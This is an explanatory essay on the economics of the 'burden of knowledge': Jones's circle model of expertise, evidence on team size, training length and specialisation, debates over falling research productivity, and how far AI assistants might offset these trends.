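# Can AI Offset the Burden of Knowledge, and How Much Faster Would Research Go?

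## What the burden of knowledge is and what AI is expected to change

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before they can add to a field. Economists use the idea to explain why scientists and inventors train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams than their predecessors did. They also think it partly explains a long decline in how much each unit of research effort produces. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because the burden comes from the limit on how much one person can learn, and a program trained on most of the world's published text does not share that limit.

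Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, gave the idea its name. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, argued that as technology advances and knowledge accumulates, each generation of innovators may have more to study than the one before. The argument rests on two facts. People have to study to reach the knowledge frontier, the edge of a field's existing knowledge, where new contributions start. The people who reach it then push it outward. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, applied this to Newton's line about standing on the shoulders of giants, noting that one has to climb the giants first.

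In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) read out Einstein's 1932 remark that knowledge had deepened in every branch of science while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Einstein concluded that each investigator would inevitably work on a smaller and smaller section of the whole.

If a researcher has time to absorb Q papers and N exist, the share that researcher can know is Q/N. With Q fixed, the share shrinks as fast as N grows. In the 2010 paper, Jones put the growth of the journal literature at 5.5% a year, which doubles it every 13 years. Paper counts exaggerate the problem, because most papers have no bearing on most research, and textbooks compress old results until a student can learn in a week what once took someone a career. The burden is what remains after that compression,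 which is harder to measure than the number of papers.

Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which takes up years that would otherwise go to discovery. They can also keep the studying manageable by learning a narrower field, but then each of them is less able to carry out a broad idea alone and needs colleagues. The Wright brothers designed and flew an aircraft as a pair, whereas the jet engines of a modern airliner draw on some thirty doctoral disciplines by Jones's count. Economists therefore look for longer training and larger teams as symptoms of the burden. They also look for lower research productivity, meaning less progress per unit of research effort, usually measured as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Lower productivity has a rival explanation, called "fishing out": the easiest discoveries come first, and the remaining ones would be harder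 however well trained the researcher was.

### The hope placed in AI

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from nearly all available text, so it covers quantum mechanics, tax law and protein chemistry, a wider range than any person covers. Jones explains why this breadth could help with discovery as well as with looking things up. In his account, new ideas are largely new combinations of existing ingredients, and there are far too many possible combinations for anyone to try them all. People rely on expertise to pick the promising ones, which keeps them near their own field. When they move far from it, their work tends to have less impact, a loss that economists call the pivot penalty. A model that can draw on more ingredients, at a very low price per question, could search combinations that no specialist would think of.

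*Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a kind of filter that condenses existing knowledge, which human researchers then recombine into new ideas. Condensing saves researchers effort, but it can discard knowledge that would later have proved valuable. In the model, better AI raises research productivity when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, and can lower it in between. Present-day science is presumably near the abundant end, where better AI would raise productivity, though theory alone cannot establish that.

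### Three meanings of "faster research"

The claim that AI speeds up research can mean that tasks take less time, that researchers produce more, or that progress is faster. People often offer evidence for one of these as if it settled another.

A task speed-up makes a single research task faster or cheaper. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives an example from economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Output is what researchers produce and can count, such as papers, patents or lines of code. The rate of progress is the speed of improvement in whatever the research targets, such as chip density, survival with a given heart disease or productivity across an economy. Statistical software gave economists an enormous task speed-up, but Jones sees no matching leap in how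 fast they come to understand the economy. In his San Francisco talk, he admitted that it is hard to know how to measure such understanding. Still, an acceleration anywhere near as large as the task speed-up would be difficult to miss.

Counts of output are misleading for a different reason. GNoME, a system from the AI company Google DeepMind, learned from the known stable materials and then suggested about ten times as many new ones, according to Jones. But somebody still has to make each material, test it and find a use for it. If laboratories were already short of time, a longer list of candidates does little to speed up the arrival of better solar panels. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, repeats a comparison with widening a highway when a tollbooth is causing the jam. The tollbooth represents a bottleneck, meaning a task that limits the whole process because improving the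 other tasks cannot make up for it.

The rate of progress also depends on which outcome is measured. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shape a protein folds into. It enormously sped up progress in knowledge of protein shapes. Its effect on survival from a particular cancer is far smaller, because designing a drug takes many experimental steps after the shape is known, and its effect on life expectancy is smaller still. Two people who agree on every fact about AlphaFold can therefore disagree about whether AI has accelerated biology. Forecasts differ partly for the same reason. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl report in *AI in Science* (2026) that the economist Daron Acemoglu's very low estimate covers the whole economy and leaves out changes to science, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten.

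### Offsetting the burden or reversing it

Offsetting the burden of knowledge means stopping its effects from growing, so that it no longer lengthens training, enlarges teams, or lowers research productivity any further. Reversing it means regaining past losses, so that newcomers could reach the frontier as young as their grandparents' generation did.

The Q/N arithmetic gives a rough sense of how demanding each would be. Suppose AI doubled the amount of literature a researcher could absorb. With the literature growing at 5.5% a year, the share the researcher knows would be back at its old level after 13 years and would keep falling. Offsetting the burden permanently would require the amount a researcher can absorb to grow by 5.5% every year, and reversing it would require faster growth. If AI also makes the literature grow faster, the required rate rises too. A system that let researchers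 do without some of the learning would reduce the need to keep up with this growth, so it has more potential than better tutoring.

Jones also asks whether AI will merely sustain the economy's past rate of progress or increase it. American income per head has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the human research workforce has already expanded a great deal, while growth has kept to roughly its old pace. A vast supply of artificial researchers therefore might not speed up growth, even though standard growth models predict that more researchers bring more of it. Even sustaining the current pace would be an achievement. If AI only halted the decline in research productivity, a steady number of researchers could keep growth where it is.

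The trend toward later achievement in science has reversed at least once, in physics between 1900 and 1927, when quantum mechanics took shape. According to Jones, Nobel-winning physicists of that period finished their doctorates and did their great work at younger and younger ages, while both ages kept rising in other fields. The ages in physics rose again once the new theory was established in the late 1920s. The likely explanation is that a revolution in theory makes much of the old learning unnecessary for a time, so physicists had less to learn, though they learned no faster. AI might have a similar effect by finding simpler theories, but if it added results without simplifying anything, researchers would have more to learn.

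### What AI systems can do in research

How much learning AI can spare a researcher depends on how much of the work the researcher still directs. A researcher directs an AI assistant and uses its work, whereas an AI agent carries out a long, multi-step task largely on its own. A researcher with an assistant must still know enough to pose a sensible question and notice a wrong answer. Jones warns that errors are very hard to check outside one's own expertise, which is where a narrow specialist would most want help. A researcher with an agent needs less knowledge along the way but has more to check at the end. Agrawal and colleagues analyse AI as an aid to scientists, and they assume that human judgment, roughly the ability to weigh what matters in a given context, will be hard for AI to match over the next ten years or so. Much of what they conclude about AI in science depends on this assumption.

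As of December 2026, AI systems write code, review literature, build datasets, predict protein structures and propose new materials, and they help mathematicians solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for more than a century. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in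 September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November. In the Riemann work, Claude's role was somewhere between assistant and agent. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

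In April 2026, as Jones observed, the most successful AI discovery tools were still specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which lack the breadth behind the hope that AI can offset the burden of knowledge. Claude is a general model, so the Riemann proof is better evidence for that hope than anything Jones had then. But the proof is in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking and a computer can check the result, so it is weaker evidence for fields that depend on experiments.

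### From learning to absorbing

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: generating a question, generating an idea, generating a design, and testing. They multiply the stages' productivities together, so one very weak stage lowers the productivity of the whole process. The burden of knowledge also affects the work before the first stage and after the last, as in the development of a new cancer drug. Someone first has to learn enough biology to see which mutation is worth pursuing. Since nobody learns all of it, the project then has to combine the expertise of several people, including structural biologists and chemists. They do the tasks that need only a computer, such as analysing data and predicting the shape of a protein. Next they experiment on cells, then on animals, then on people. Finally, other researchers check the result and absorb it, which may add to what newcomers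 to the field have to learn.

The steps in research are thus learning, combining expertise, doing the tasks, experimenting, and checking and absorbing the results. AI can be far ahead at one step while people are stuck at another. Computers checked the Riemann proof within a day, but people have hardly begun to absorb it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself called it unreadable.

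## How growing knowledge lengthens training, narrows expertise and enlarges teams

The burden of knowledge most directly affects two steps of research, learning a field and combining several people's expertise. Jones illustrates the link between them with the invention of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. The project lagged until Federico Faggin took over that step, which probably nobody else in the world knew how to do. Jones built a mathematical model of situations like this one, and the model helps identify where AI could make a difference.

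### Jones's model

In the model, all knowledge lies on a circle with a circumference of 1. Electronics might occupy one stretch of it and biochemistry another. At any given time, knowledge has the same depth, D, all the way round. Someone who wants to innovate picks a place on the circle and a breadth, b, which is the fraction of the circle to master, and then has to learn everything in that stretch up to the frontier. The amount to learn is b times D, and the cost of learning it is

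E = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how fast the cost climbs. With ε equal to 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

Depth, D, changes as technology advances. Jones writes D = X^δ, where X is the productivity of the economy. If δ is positive, each advance adds to what the next generation has to learn. Jones leaves the sign of δ open because new ideas sometimes replace or simplify old ones. He has in mind the "paradigm shifts" of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientific revolutions replace an old framework with a new one. When that happens, as it probably did with quantum mechanics, D falls while X rises, and δ is negative.

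Trained innovators get ideas at random moments. Each idea requires a breadth of expertise, k, drawn from a distribution F. An innovator with breadth b can carry out the idea alone if k is no larger than b, which happens with probability F(b). Otherwise the innovator needs colleagues who cover the rest of the required expertise. The smallest sufficient team has k/b members, rounded up.

In the model, breadth also makes a person more inventive. Individual productivity rises with b^β, where β is positive, because someone who knows more facts and methods has more to build on. Scholars have long disagreed about whether generalists or specialists are more creative, as Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili describe in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*. Those who favor generalists argue that they have more to combine. If β were close to zero, narrow expertise would do little harm to growth.

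People in the model keep studying until a little more breadth would cost as much as it would add to their income. Given the formulas above, they spend a fixed share of lifetime income on education, so if incomes grow at rate g, education spending also grows at g, whether or not the frontier is moving away. Longer training is therefore poor evidence of a rising burden of knowledge, even under Jones's own theory.

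Narrowing expertise is better evidence, because it occurs only if knowledge accumulates faster than richer generations expand their learning. When spending on education grows at g, the amount people learn grows at g/ε, while the depth of knowledge grows at δg. Breadth therefore grows at (1/ε − δ)g, which is negative only if δ is greater than 1/ε. Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year, ε is 2 and δ is 1. People then learn 1% more each year, but depth grows by 2%, so breadth shrinks by about 1% a year and halves in roughly 70 years.

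The long-run growth rate of the economy in the model is

g = (1 − σ)n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

where n is population growth and σ measures how much researchers in the same specialty duplicate each other's work. The remaining symbol, χ, is the effect of existing technology on how productive innovators are, and it is negative if earlier researchers have fished out the best ideas. Take n as 1%, σ as 0.25 and χ as 0.5. If expertise keeps a constant breadth, growth is 1.5% a year. If the burden term β(δ − 1/ε) is 0.25, growth falls to 1%. Lowering χ from 0.5 to 0.25 would have had exactly the same effect, so growth figures alone cannot separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out. That is why Jones turned to data on individual inventors.

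### Adding an AI assistant to the model

A simplified case shows how depth affects team size. Suppose k is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and each person can learn half a unit of knowledge. When depth is 1, a person masters half the circle and can carry out half of all ideas alone. The other half need two people, so the average team has 1.5 members. If depth doubles, the same learning covers only a quarter of the circle. Ideas are then equally likely to need one, two, three or four people, and the average team grows to 2.5.

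If every researcher has an AI assistant that covers another 0.25 of the circle, each pair again covers 0.5, and the values return to their earlier levels.

| Depth of knowledge | Breadth learned | Breadth from AI | Chance of working alone | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | none | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | none | 25% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | none | 12.5% | 4.5 |
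| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 37.5% | 1.9 |

Doubling depth again removes part of the gain, even though the assistant in the last row must know twice as much to cover the same 0.25. The gain is also smaller if only the person with the idea has an assistant, because the average team at depth 2 is then 1.75 people rather than 1.5.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant's expertise reaches the frontier. In Jones's model, knowing nine-tenths of what there is to know about a stretch of the circle has no value, because an idea needs people who have mastered all of it. By that standard, the fair amount that Hoff and Mazor knew about chips would not count, and an AI system with good textbook knowledge of every field, but not the last tenth, would add no breadth. In real projects, an incomplete grasp of a neighbouring field is often useful, but an assistant's value still depends heavily on how deep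 its knowledge goes.

In Jones's model, innovators find colleagues at once, and the colleagues help without pay. Large teams are therefore only a symptom of narrow expertise, which slows growth by making researchers less inventive, through the term b^β. An AI assistant that only replaced colleagues in carrying out ideas would shrink teams without speeding up growth. To speed up growth, it would also have to help researchers have more or better ideas. In practice, team members have to find one another, explain things and share the rewards, so replacing colleagues would have some value. Jones mentions these drawbacks but leaves them out of the equations.

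AI could also affect other parts of the model. Better teaching would make a given amount of knowledge easier to learn. Jones thought faster transfer of knowledge could in principle outpace the growth of knowledge, though he expected physiological limits on how quickly people learn. Simpler theories would reduce D, but many new results would increase it. A system that took over routine parts of a project would reduce k, the breadth of knowledge people need to develop an idea.

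### What patents reveal about inventors

Jones tested the model on 2.1 million U.S. patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average patent had 1.70 inventors at the start of the period and 2.25 at the end. Among patents from American inventors, teams grew by about 17% a decade. Team size trended upward in all 36 technological categories.

To measure specialisation, he looked at people who patented alone and checked whether their next patent fell into a different one of the patent office's 414 classes. He left out teams because a specialist can patent in many fields by joining other people's projects. He compared only patents filed within three years of each other, because people with longer gaps between patents are more likely to change fields and the data cut off long gaps near the end. A little over half of the consecutive patents crossed into another class, and that share fell by about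 6% a decade. The decline appeared in 34 of the 36 categories.

Patents do not record inventors' ages, so Jones wrote a program that submitted the names and zip codes of 224,152 inventors to a public website of birthdays. It found a unique match for 56,281. The patents listed zip codes only for inventors who had not yet assigned their rights to an employer or anyone else, so the sample leans towards people who worked independently at some point. Jones then kept only those who first appeared from 1985 onwards, between the ages of 25 and 35, to be reasonably sure that he was seeing their first patent. That left 6,541 people, whose average age at first patent rose by a little over 0.6 years a decade. Age at first patent is a rough measure of the length of training, because it also includes any years spent working before the patent.

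Surprisingly, the model predicts that inventors in deep fields train for no longer than inventors in shallow ones. Jones reasons that because people can choose their field, fewer would enter a deep field if it offered lower incomes, and the reduced competition would raise incomes there until they were equal across fields. Since everyone spends the same share of income on education, training would be equally long everywhere. Inventors in deep fields would cope by learning a narrower part of their field and working in larger teams.

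The data fit this well. In 30 of the 36 categories, inventors were on average 29 at their first patent, and the average for nuclear technology and X-rays was close to that for furniture. Team size varied widely, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Jones also measured the knowledge behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on back. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, but their inventors were at most about a tenth of a year older for each standard deviation in the count. Part of the agreement on age comes from the method, because the comparison across categories included only people aged 23 to 33, and averages within such a narrow range cannot differ much. But Jones got similar results with other age ranges. In the version published in 2009, Jones describes the finding a little more cautiously, as "little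 variation across fields".

### Later starts among Nobel laureates and great inventors

Patent data cover ordinary inventors over 25 years. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005) covers a longer period, using the ages at which Nobel laureates and inventors listed in technological almanacs did their most important work. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after adjusting for changes in the mix of fields and countries.

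An ageing population could produce the same trend. If there are more 50-year-old scientists, more of the great discoveries will come from 50-year-olds, even if no individual has become slower to make one. Jones compared scientists with athletes, whose age at their greatest achievements did not rise. This is weak evidence against the ageing explanation, because nobody in his data broke a track and field world record or won baseball's most-valuable-player award after 40, so a growing number of people in their fifties would not have affected the athletes' results. His statistical model is more convincing because it directly includes the population's changing age distribution. It estimates that innovative careers began at about 23 at the beginning of the century and 31 at the end, with no gain after middle age to make up for the delay. Someone who stays productive until 60 loses about a fifth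 of their working years by starting at 31 instead of 23.

Later doctorates account for part of the delay. According to US National Research Council figures that Jones cites, the age at which people finished doctorates rose in all major fields between 1967 and 1986 because programmes took longer.

### The pivot penalty

Narrow expertise should also put researchers at a disadvantage when they change direction. Hill, Yin and colleagues, including Jones, measured this "pivot penalty". They scored how far researchers had moved by comparing the mix of journals cited in a new paper with the mix in the same person's earlier papers. According to Nature Asia (2025), the data cover 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015. The further researchers moved, the fewer citations their new work received and the less likely it was to be among the most-cited 5%. They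 also had more trouble getting it published. Patents followed a similar pattern.

The penalty has grown steeper over the past five decades, as one would expect if fields have deepened and a newcomer's effort covers less of each one. This increase also fits Jones's earlier finding that lone inventors change fields less often than they used to.

The penalty may arise because people change fields when their work is going badly, rather than because of the move itself. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a partial check, since it drew researchers from many fields to one subject for reasons unrelated to how their careers were going. COVID-19 papers generally had a high impact because demand for them was strong, but those by researchers from distant fields had markedly less impact than those by researchers from nearby ones. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty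 in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might also explain the penalty, and thought the study should have looked more at the benefits of pivoting.

How much AI could reduce the penalty depends on why newcomers do badly. A well-informed assistant could help them a good deal if the reason is that they do not know the field's methods and past failures, but it would help much less if the reason is that editors and readers in the new field have never heard of them.

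### Rival explanations

Research teams have grown in almost every field. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) cites a count showing that team size rose during the second half of the twentieth century in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science, and 24 of 27 fields in the arts and humanities. In mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%.

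Expensive equipment explains larger teams in some fields, since physicists who need a particle accelerator have to share it. It cannot explain them in mathematics, or in the social sciences, where the share of papers by teams in the same count rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000. Cheaper travel and communication could have enlarged teams in every field. So could changing customs of authorship, particularly in laboratory sciences, where people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements are now listed as authors. Academics who need more publications for promotion can also spread their risk by joining several projects, and some funders favour large collaborations. For patents, Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang argue that firms largely decide which inventors can work together, and that most models of inventor teams leave this out.

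All of these could enlarge teams even if the burden of knowledge did not grow, but they do not readily explain why people who patent alone have become less likely to change fields.

Longer training has other possible explanations too. Employers may ask for higher qualifications because more applicants have them, which economists call credentialism. Young scientists may also stay in temporary posts because grants pay for trainees while permanent positions are scarce. Jones's best reply is that inventors have become more specialised while starting later. If knowledge had not grown, a narrower field should have taken less time to learn. This reply is good but not conclusive, because the same pattern could arise if credentialism lengthened training while a larger research workforce encouraged specialisation.

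How much AI can change depends on why teams have grown and training has lengthened. An assistant that supplies missing expertise could shrink a team that exists because no member knows enough, but not one that formed to share a telescope, and it would not shorten the wait for a permanent post.

### The release of Soviet mathematics

The effect of knowledge would be easier to isolate if a large amount of it arrived suddenly in some fields and not in others. Something close to this happened in mathematics around 1990. The Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians, but its government restricted their travel and their publications abroad, and few Western researchers read Russian. When the restrictions ended, decades of results quickly reached the West. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years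 and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor told him that colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems.

Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields where Soviet mathematicians had contributed most (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three where they had contributed least. The sample was about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010, none with a Soviet author, so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not affect the result. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the Soviet-rich subfields, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the Soviet-poor ones. After adjusting for differences between subfields and years, they estimated that teams grew by an extra 8% where more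 Soviet knowledge had arrived. The journal version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports that teams grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields.

Mathematicians in those subfields began to cite Soviet work more and became more specialised. The number of topics an author had published on over the previous five years fell by about 7% relative to authors in the Soviet-poor subfields. When the same individuals were followed over time, the fall was only about 1%, so most of the narrowing came from a change in who was publishing. This would be expected if people choose their breadth early in their careers. There is no obvious reason why cheaper communication, costly equipment or new customs of authorship would affect partial differential equations more than commutative algebra, or would begin to do so after 1990.

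Competition for jobs is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive and more often moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing. People under that pressure might collaborate more to protect themselves. Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Japanese journals, since Japan received no notable influx of Soviet mathematicians, and found an increase of about the same size. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because mathematicians compete for jobs internationally.

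The timing also leaves some doubt. The gap between the two groups of subfields was stable until 1990, which supports the study, but its later widening took about eight years to become statistically significant and continued for another twelve. A slow response makes sense if it depends on new generations choosing what to learn, but a longer delay gives other causes more time to act. The effect also shrank to between 4% and 5% when the authors compared the Soviet-rich subfields with all the others, and it was no longer significant when they ranked all 33 subfields on a continuous scale.

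An extra 8% is about a quarter of the 33% growth in team size in the Soviet-rich subfields. The share of team growth due to new knowledge could be higher, because ordinary growth of knowledge presumably enlarged teams in the Soviet-poor subfields too. It could be lower in sciences that depend on expensive equipment. Many results released at once may also be harder to absorb than the same number spread over decades, so the estimate may not apply to the gradual growth of knowledge that Jones had in mind. It may better predict what happens if AI systems start to release new mathematics faster than mathematicians can learn it.

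## How much of the fall in research productivity the burden explains

Larger teams do not by themselves slow progress, because a team twice the size might produce twice as much. To find out whether research yields less than it used to, economists compare a field's progress with the effort behind it, using the identity

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

By definition, if growth stays the same while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this definition to several industries and to the American economy as a whole. This Jones is Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, not Benjamin Jones, who named the burden of knowledge.

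### Measuring effort and progress

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated the "effective number of researchers" by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of college-educated men. This is the number of such men the money could have hired, rather than a count of actual researchers, so it also reflects spending on equipment.

The economists measured progress differently in each case. For chips they used growth in the number of transistors on a processor, for crops growth in yield per acre, and for a disease the years of life saved as its death rate falls. For the whole economy they used growth in total factor productivity, which is how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Progress was hardest to measure for individual firms, where they used growth in sales, employment and stock-market value,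 all of which can rise for reasons unrelated to invention.

| What improves | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7 |
| Cotton yields, including pest control | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | did not fall |
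| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | 10 |
| Cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | 116 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9-fold | 6 |

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, a pattern known as Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. The figure drops to 8 if each firm's research spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors.

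The decline is less steady in medicine. Research productivity in cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006.

Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports that research productivity fell about as fast in German firms as in American ones, and faster in Chinese ones, while in Japan it rose in some industries and fell in others. In computer vision, the number of researchers grew about tenfold without visibly faster progress on standard tests. A second review, Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds "considerable consensus about what the data show", despite intense debate about what they mean.

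### Is the fall real?

Researchers may have turned to goals that the chosen measure misses. Crop scientists also breed plants that survive drought or need less pesticide, and neither trait adds much to yields in a good year. Clancy accepts this but doubts that the shift is large enough to explain the measured fall in productivity. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by between 83% and 95%.

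A deeper objection is that research productivity is measured by percentage growth. In Clancy's example, a cook invents one new recipe a year. That is 10% growth when the world has 10 recipes and 1% when it has 100. By the identity above, the cook's research productivity has fallen tenfold, though the cook works as well as before and has no more to learn. Clancy replies that standard growth models already allow for this, because researchers' tools improve as the economy grows and should keep the percentage steady. He also thinks people care about percentage growth because they are used to it. Both replies are reasonable, but some of the measured fall could still occur even if no researcher found anything harder to learn. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

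### What could cause it

At least five things could lower research productivity, and AI's breadth would help with some of them much more than with others.

AI's breadth of knowledge addresses the burden of knowledge more directly than it does the other possible causes of falling research productivity, because a system that knows the neighbouring fields could supply some of what a narrow specialist lacks.

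Even if AI removed the burden of knowledge, fishing out would still make research harder, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. An assistant that has read everything might find easy ideas that people missed because finding them meant combining knowledge from two distant fields. That would help until those ideas ran out too.

When some researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas. In one calculation, Bloom and colleagues assumed that doubling research effort yields only about 1.7 times as much. Research productivity in the whole economy then takes 17 years to halve instead of 13, so duplication on this scale would account for a little under a quarter of the decline. An AI system could warn a researcher that somebody has already tried an experiment. It could do less about two firms racing for the same patent, since they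 usually know about each other. AI might also create duplication. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites evidence that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8, so researchers who all consult such models may try the same things.

As research expands, it may also draw in less able people. Bloom and colleagues' method already allows for some of this, because less able researchers should earn less and so add less to R&D spending. This adjustment is imperfect if college graduates as a group have become less exceptional, but the results were similar when they divided R&D spending by national income per head instead of graduates' earnings. AI could plausibly help, though more by raising the standard of ordinary work than through its breadth of knowledge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence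 in Scientific Research* reports that less skilled people gained most in experiments on writing and coding.

Finally, markets may have become worse at turning ideas into growth. A firm may invent a better product and still fail to take customers from a worse one. AI that knows more science would not help with this, and more ideas would meet the same obstacle. Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes that such AI would not address either. Established firms may have shifted to defensive research that protects their position, and governments have cut public research spending as a share of the economy.

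### The case that ideas are as easy to find as ever

Substantial evidence now supports the explanation based on markets. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues therefore measured the link from R&D to patents separately from the link from patents to growth, using US patents matched to census records that cover nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021.

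On the first link, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose by about half. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% later obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained about 4.6% more. To check that the newer patents were not trivial, the economists counted citations from other firms. They also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Per dollar of R&D, both counts were higher at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell steeply.

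On the second link, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this association strengthened over the four decades. But the growth that firms had in common, regardless of their own patenting, declined from the early 2000s, so the economy as a whole got less growth per patent.

Part of the disagreement comes from which firms were sampled. Bloom and colleagues studied listed firms, whose patents per R&D dollar ended slightly lower. But manufacturers' share of patents fell from above 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, as firms in software, professional services and wholesale took over much of the patenting. Many of the newer innovators are small or unlisted, and a study of listed firms would miss them.

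### How far to trust patents

Patents measure ideas more directly than growth does, but they have faults too. Firms keep some inventions secret, and patent counts would miss any decline in those. Firms also take out patents to obstruct rivals, which is why the economists excluded citations that a firm made to itself. Patent law and examiners' habits also change.

To separate such changes from the effect of R&D, Fort and colleagues estimated how many patents the average firm obtained in each five-year period after allowing for its research effort. They did this in 18 ways and found a clear long-run decline in only two. But one of those two is the most natural version, which counts patents and adjusts for R&D spending. They acknowledge that in this version patents grew much more slowly than spending alone would predict, which gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to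 obtain. The corresponding results for citations and breakthroughs show no steady decline.

Whether the two studies really contradict each other depends on what a patent stands for. In the standard model, let A be the stock of existing ideas and γ a number for how quickly new ones get harder to find as the stock grows. With c as a constant,

new ideas per researcher = c × A^(1 − γ)

research productivity = c × A^(−γ)

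The second line is the first divided by A, because research productivity measures new ideas relative to the existing stock. If γ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many new ideas, but research productivity halves. Fort and colleagues measured something close to the first line, and Bloom and colleagues measured the second, so both could be right.

They could not both be right if each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, which is how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. In that case, patents per researcher should have fallen along with research productivity. Fort and colleagues partly answer the first reading with their finding that the percentage growth rate of the stock of American patents rose over the period. But R&D roughly tripled, so that growth rate would have had to roughly triple too for research productivity to hold steady.

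The evidence on markets is easier to interpret. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives the hypothetical example of seed companies that keep breeding better varieties, which farmers don't buy because they are unaware of them or wary of the risk. Yields would stagnate even though the research was going well. The article cites work showing that less productive American firms have taken market share from more productive ones, and that firms behind their industry's leader now catch up more slowly. EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, adds that a slower-growing labour force has reduced the number of start-ups. Rivalry could also matter. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) find in *The rising returns to R&D* that research in American manufacturing has become more effective, but so has competitors' research, which makes each innovation obsolete sooner and reduces how much it adds to growth.

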